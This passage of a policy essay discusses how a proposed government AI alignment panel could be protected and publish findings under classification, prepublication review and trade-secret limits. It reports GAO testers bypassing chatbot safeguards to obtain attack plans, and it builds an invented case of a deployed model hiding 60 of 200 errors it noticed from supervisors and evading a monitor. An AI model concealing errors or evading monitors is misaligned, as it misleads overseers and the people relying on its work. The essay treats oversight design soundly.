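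The panel's funding would be better protected than its members, but not completely. An agency could not lawfully spend the panel's budget line on something else, but a White House might refuse to release the money. The panel would then need Congress or a court to act. Contracts with several agencies would not protect the panel from an order that covered all of them. The rules on company ties could remain in force, but a President who had replaced the members could also replace the official who granted waivers from those rules.

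A report is hard to take back once Congress has it, which favors short, frequent reports over one large study every two years. If a panel tells the committees in March that a model evades its monitors and is dismissed in April, lawmakers still have the finding and can ask the agency what it has done about it.

The statute could also let nearly finished work continue after the panel lost its quorum. Any remaining member could deliver a report that the full panel had already approved, and the staff could send Congress the evidence behind unfinished ones. The statute could require the President to tell the committees within seven days of removing a member or withdrawing a clearance, and to give a reason. These rules would make it much harder to empty the panel unnoticed, though they would not reinstate anyone.

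## What could it publish?

Congress can read a classified report, but most of the people who could use a finding about alignment cannot, including academics who might explain a model's fault and civilian customers who run that model. Officials would decide which findings to classify, and the panel's members would have to sign secrecy agreements before they saw any files. Developers would also have their own secrets to protect.

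### Who decides that a finding is secret

The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can make a new decision to classify something. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fit one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods, or the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. (Nuclear weapons data come under the separate "born secret" rule.)

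Panel members would not have the authority to classify new information. When they summarized classified files, they would have to copy the classification markings into their own text. If they discovered something new that they thought needed protection, they would treat it as classified and send it to the responsible agency, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be secret, they must leave it unclassified, although this rule gives nobody a right to sue.

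The ban on using secrecy to hide embarrassment is limited, because a misaligned model in active use is both embarrassing and a vulnerability. An official who mainly wanted to spare the agency could truthfully cite the vulnerability, and proving the other motive would be very hard. The ban would help more with past mistakes. If an office ignored three warnings about a model it has since withdrawn, an enemy has little left to exploit, so the security reason for secrecy is weaker.

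Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging. This is a particular problem for a panel that compares agencies. For example, even if three agencies had each publicly admitted that a model made odd mistakes, a report showing that all three had the same fault could be classified.

Cleared members who think a marking is wrong can challenge it. The order requires agencies to protect challengers from retribution, provide an impartial reviewer and allow an appeal to an interagency panel. This procedure does not cover texts submitted for prepublication review, so members should contest the markings on their official report instead of waiting to write an article about it.

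The order still seems to be in force. *Exemption 1*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to one part of the freedom of information law, names it as the governing order, and there was no sign of a replacement as of early December 2026. But a President can replace the order at any time, and can also bypass its usual procedures. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in July that former officials feared intelligence secrets would be exposed. For an alignment panel, selective release would be a subtler danger, since an official free to declassify anything could publish only the passages that make a program look good.

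### Three ways to divide a report

The panel could write a secret report and add a public summary. This is the easiest form to write, because the panel can use all its evidence without worrying about who will read it. But the summary is usually written last, and it may say little more than that the panel found ways to improve oversight of a model. Outsiders could not tell whether the evidence supported that finding.

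In a public report with a classified annex, the public text is the main document and has to make sense without the annex, so the body must support it with evidence it can publish. The executive order directs officials to use a classified addendum "whenever practicable" if only a small part of a document is secret.

The third option is to write separate reports. One might describe experiments on a commercial model, and the other the same model's behavior on a secret network. Researchers without clearances could help write the first, and a journal could publish it. However, the first report might badly mislead readers if the model behaved well in the experiments and much worse on the secret network. It should at least mention that a companion study exists, if officials allow it.

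A public report with a classified annex is probably the best default, and Congress has already written a usable clause for it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, contains the provision that created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Under subsection (f), the Deputy Secretary of Defense must submit the committee's report to Congress "in unclassified form", may add a classified annex, and must make the unclassified part available to the public.

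The last of these duties matters because the government can withhold unclassified documents. The White House withheld the framework for reviewing frontier models under Executive Order 14409, although the order did not classify it. In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more power to withhold such documents, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. The proposal would let the Secretary of Defense withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is not secret but is still restricted by the government.

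Subsection (f) has gaps that a statute for an alignment panel should close. It sets a deadline for the report to reach Congress but none for publication. It does not limit what can go into the annex, so the public part could be only two pages long. The section also expires at the end of 2027, after which the department could argue that it no longer had to publish anything.

If the body had no duty to publish, outsiders would have to file freedom of information requests. The law's exemption for secret records covers only those that are "in fact properly classified", so requesters could challenge a study's classification in court. The government granted just under 50 percent of all requests in fiscal 2025, the lowest share since 2010, according to New York Times data in Reason's *Trump promised transparency. His administration keeps finding new ways to hide records* (2026). Requests for studies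 of secret AI systems would probably succeed less often.

### Why the open part should come first

If the authors start with a classified draft, they have to remove the classified material before they can publish it. A reviewer then checks each remaining sentence for traces of that material, and the safest choice is to cut any sentence that raises doubt. The argument may also stop making sense without its main example.

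If they start with an open draft, the reviewer has much less to remove. The panel could work in this order:

1. Before members see any secret files, they write down the question, the method and what they already know from public research.
2. They run whatever experiments they can on commercial models, with invented data.
3. They write the main text from those results.
4. They study the secret files and put what they learn in the annex.
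5. They revise the main text where the files contradict it, and send the reviewer a list of the changes.

The reviewer can then concentrate on the fifth step, because nobody had read the files when the earlier text was written. The government can still classify experiments that the panel runs for it, but an official would have to explain how a test on invented data could damage national security.

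The order won't work if a fault appears only after a contractor retrains the model on secret data, because the commercial version wouldn't have it. The panel should then say in the main text that its open experiments could not settle the question, instead of presenting them as reassuring.

The authors should also ask for early declassification. Officials must set a date or event for it, normally no more than ten years away, though they can extend this to 25 years for sensitive material. A model may be obsolete within a year, so ten years is far too long to keep research on it secret. An event would be a better choice, such as the last agency ending its use of that version of the model.

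### What members would have to sign

Besides the panel's official reports, its members' own articles, talks and books could also need approval. Judge Paul Niemeyer, writing for a federal appeals court in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), described the rules. Everyone who receives classified information signs a promise never to disclose it to unauthorized people. A second agreement, Form 4414, covers sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods. The signer must submit for review any writing, including novels, that contains such information, describes related activities, or may derive from it.

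Both agreements bind the signer for life. The Knight First Amendment Institute's annotated copy of *Form 4414* highlights the government's promise to complete its review within 30 working days and a clause that gives the government any royalties from disclosures that break the agreement. The agreements do not remove the signer's rights under whistleblower law, so a member could still report a danger to Congress or an inspector general through the proper channels.

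Agencies add their own rules. These were the ones in force when the court ruled in 2021:

| Agency | What authors must submit | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Texts that mention the agency, or intelligence matters on subjects where the author had access to secrets | Generally 30 days, but longer for long or complex texts |
| Defense Department | Official department information on military matters, national security or subjects of significant concern | Authors should allow 10 working days for articles and 30 for books |
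| NSA | Texts that might contain information not approved for release | A goal of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence community or national security | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

Each agency can send a text to other agencies with an interest in it, which makes the review take longer. Authors can appeal, but at first only within the agency. The CIA's rules cover anyone bound by its secrecy agreement, and the Defense Department's rules cover contractors too, so these rules would also apply to outside advisers.

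### Edgar v. Haines

Five former employees of national security agencies challenged these rules in 2019, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* describes a system that bars millions of current and former government workers from writing about their service without permission. The plaintiffs argued that the rules were vague, gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines.

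Their experiences suggest that reviewers often take longer, and cut more, than they need to. The CIA took 11 months to review one of Melvin Goodman's books. Richard Immerman waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA. After he appealed, he could publish roughly 80 percent of what the agencies had cut. Timothy Edgar thought some of the cuts to his book were unjustified but did not contest them, partly because he wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers. These are the authors' own accounts, and the court did not test them at trial.

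The appeals court agreed that the rules could reasonably deter people from writing, which gave the plaintiffs the right to sue, but it ruled for the government. Niemeyer relied mainly on *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court took the profits of a former CIA officer who had published a book without review. He reasoned that the plaintiffs had signed their agreements voluntarily, and that agencies must read widely to catch secrets an author might reveal by accident. He compared the process to a funnel, in which authors submit a great deal and reviewers remove little.

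The former employees asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Press organizations supported them, and Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Ratcliffe* presents their argument that *Snepp* should not govern such a sprawling system. The Court declined to hear the case in 2022. The plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, so an author can still sue over particular cuts, but few researchers would have the time or money to do that for a conference paper.

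### What this would cost an alignment researcher

Historians can usually wait six months for permission to publish a book, but machine learning researchers have shorter deadlines. A professor who submits a paper to a conference might have a week to answer the referees' comments with new results. If those results need another 30-day review, she will miss the deadline.

A researcher on the body would not need a review of all her work, but she might have trouble telling which parts needed one. Once she had read secret logs of a model hiding its errors, she could not be sure whether her next idea on the subject came from those logs. She also couldn't explain to a doctoral student without a clearance why an experiment was a waste of time if the reason was secret. The safest course would be to move her open research to another topic, but the field would then lose an expert on this one.

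JASON's professors have accepted similar restrictions since 1960, so some people can clearly tolerate them. But a physicist who advises on submarine detection can presumably keep that work separate from their university research in cosmology. Alignment researchers would advise on the same subject they publish about, often using the same methods.

The publication rules would depend partly on which agency hosted the panel. Under the 2021 rules, a panel attached to the Director of National Intelligence would face an especially broad requirement, because one paragraph on military risks could make a technical paper count as a publication that discusses national security. The NSA's rule was narrower as written. A panel at CAISI whose members got their clearances through the Defense Department would probably have to follow that department's rules.

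Several measures could reduce the burden. Before their first secret briefing, members could deposit dated copies of their drafts and research plans to help them show later where an idea came from. The host could agree in writing that studies of public models with public data normally need no review. It could also assign one reviewer who understands machine learning and must decide within ten working days. Since the executive order's challenge procedure excludes texts submitted for review, the panel's charter should provide a quick appeal to someone outside the host agency.

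If only a few members read the most sensitive files, the others could publish more freely, though they would have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence.

### Developers' secrets

A finding that contains no government secrets can still contain company secrets, and training data are a common example. GAO reported in October 2024 that the developers it met would not describe their training data beyond the details they had already published. Many said only that the data included material from the public internet. A panel trying to explain why a model deceives its users would want much more detail.

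Developers have good reasons to protect some of this information. A rival could copy an expensive training method, and an attacker could use a description of a model's safeguards to get around them. But developers would also prefer to keep evidence of bad behavior out of the news, and a broad definition of trade secrets would let them.

The panel's agreements with developers should let a company ask it to withhold information about how a model was built, including code, training recipes and details of safeguards, but not findings about what the model does, such as the fact that it had lied to its operator. The company would have 15 days to point out trade secrets in the panel's draft.

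Some companies might refuse those terms, and a panel without legal powers would then have to choose between access and publication. It could reasonably keep a company's name out of the public report in exchange for better evidence, as long as every agency using the company's model was told the name.

### How the Government Accountability Office published a dangerous finding

The Government Accountability Office had to publish a result without helping anyone misuse it. In the spring of 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to test whether the chatbots would help someone plan an attack. After the investigators bypassed the platforms' safeguards, all four chatbots produced plans that the office judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours.

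GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the four platforms but refers to each by a randomly assigned letter when describing the results. The investigators replaced some of the material with redacted re-creations, altered an image and drew a simulated map. They also consulted experts about which parts of the plans they could safely verify. The four companies' comments appear in full as appendices.

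The office withheld the specific results and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the office shared its findings with the companies that asked for them. The companies could therefore fix weaknesses in their own products, and the public still learned that all four had failed.

Readers lost little in this case by not knowing which platform was which. The investigators ran the test once per platform and did not give all four the same scenario, so a ranking would have been meaningless. If they had run it hundreds of times per model, replacing the names with letters would have hidden information that buyers needed. The British investigators of Mythos 5, by contrast, named the models they tested.

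An alignment panel would usually need to publish faster than the office did. The report is dated October 16, and the office released it on November 18, about seven months after the tests. By then all four companies said they had improved their safeguards.

The office had an easier job than the panel would have. It tested public products with no secret government data, and it works for Congress, so no agency that had bought the chatbots could delay the report.

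### One finding at three levels

In an invented case, an Army command uses a commercial model to plan deliveries of spare parts. The panel checks a random sample of the model's work against the original stock records and finds 200 errors that the model had noticed, according to its logs. The model reported 140 of them to its supervisors and hid 60. It hid 45 of the 100 errors it noticed within an hour of a deadline, and 15 of the other 100.

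The panel then repeats the study with the commercial version of the model and records from an imaginary company. This time the model hides 50 of 200 errors, again mostly near deadlines. The panel could divide the evidence like this:

| Detail | Secret annex | Restricted version for the developer and other agencies | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, including any retraining by the Army | Commercial version | Named if the developer agrees, otherwise "a frontier model" |
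| Where it was used | The command, the network and the plans affected | A logistics task at a national security agency | A planning task at a government agency |
| How often it hid errors | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 in the repeat study, with a note that real use showed the same pattern | The same result, and the note if the reviewer allows it |
| How it avoided notice | Full logs and the weakness in the Army's monitor | Logs from the repeat study | A general description |
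| What to do | Which deliveries to recheck, and how to repair the monitor | How to reproduce the fault and test a fix | Check the model's work against independent records, especially near deadlines |

The secret annex goes to the Army and the congressional defense committees. It identifies deliveries that may be wrong, and an enemy would want that information.

The restricted version is unclassified, so the developer's engineers can read it without clearances. They need the logs to find the cause, but publishing every log might help someone trigger the fault. The other agencies need the model's name because they may be running it too.

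The public report omits the most striking number, 60 of 200, and the involvement of an Army command, but it keeps the parts other people can use. A hospital that plans its deliveries with the same kind of model can start checking its records. Academics can build a similar test to see whether other models do the same thing.

A cautious reviewer might object even to the sentence saying that the panel saw the pattern in real use, because an enemy could learn from it that a deployed system is unreliable. The panel could offer to remove any mention of the kind of task as well. If the reviewer still refused, the public version would describe only a laboratory result, and readers would probably take it less seriously than they should. The panel should then tell Congress that the public report understates the problem.

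### Secrecy or a deadline?

Secrecy would sometimes be justified. An enemy who knew about the deadline fault could flood the Army with false urgent requests in the hope that the model would hide more mistakes. Retraining a model may take months, and publishing a fault before then could leave users exposed. Agencies might also show the panel less if they expected it to publish its findings soon afterward.

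But the commercial version has the same fault. Foreign governments can test that version and may already know about the fault, while the hospitals and companies that use it do not. Keeping such faults secret would mostly keep the information from people who need it. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a fault exists only in a version that the government has retrained on its own data, because outsiders could not easily discover it and no civilian would be affected.

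Security researchers who find a flaw in software face a similar choice, and they commonly give the company 90 days to repair it before they publish. That practice has worked fairly well, but misalignment is harder to repair than most software bugs, and after 90 days a developer may not know whether a fix has removed the fault or only taught the model to hide it better. A fixed deadline for an alignment panel therefore needs a limited exception.

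A workable rule might require the panel to publish its open report 60 days after sending the final version to the host and Congress. The head of the host agency could delay publication once, by up to 90 days, to allow time for a repair, but would have to explain the delay to the congressional committees in writing. Within 150 days, the panel would publish everything that was not classified or a genuine trade secret, and state how many pages it had left out.

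The deadline would mainly stop officials from delaying a report that contains few secrets. It could not force the release of properly classified information, and an agency could still abuse the categories. If officials classified an entire report, the panel could publish its date and length, and Congress could ask why none of it could be released.
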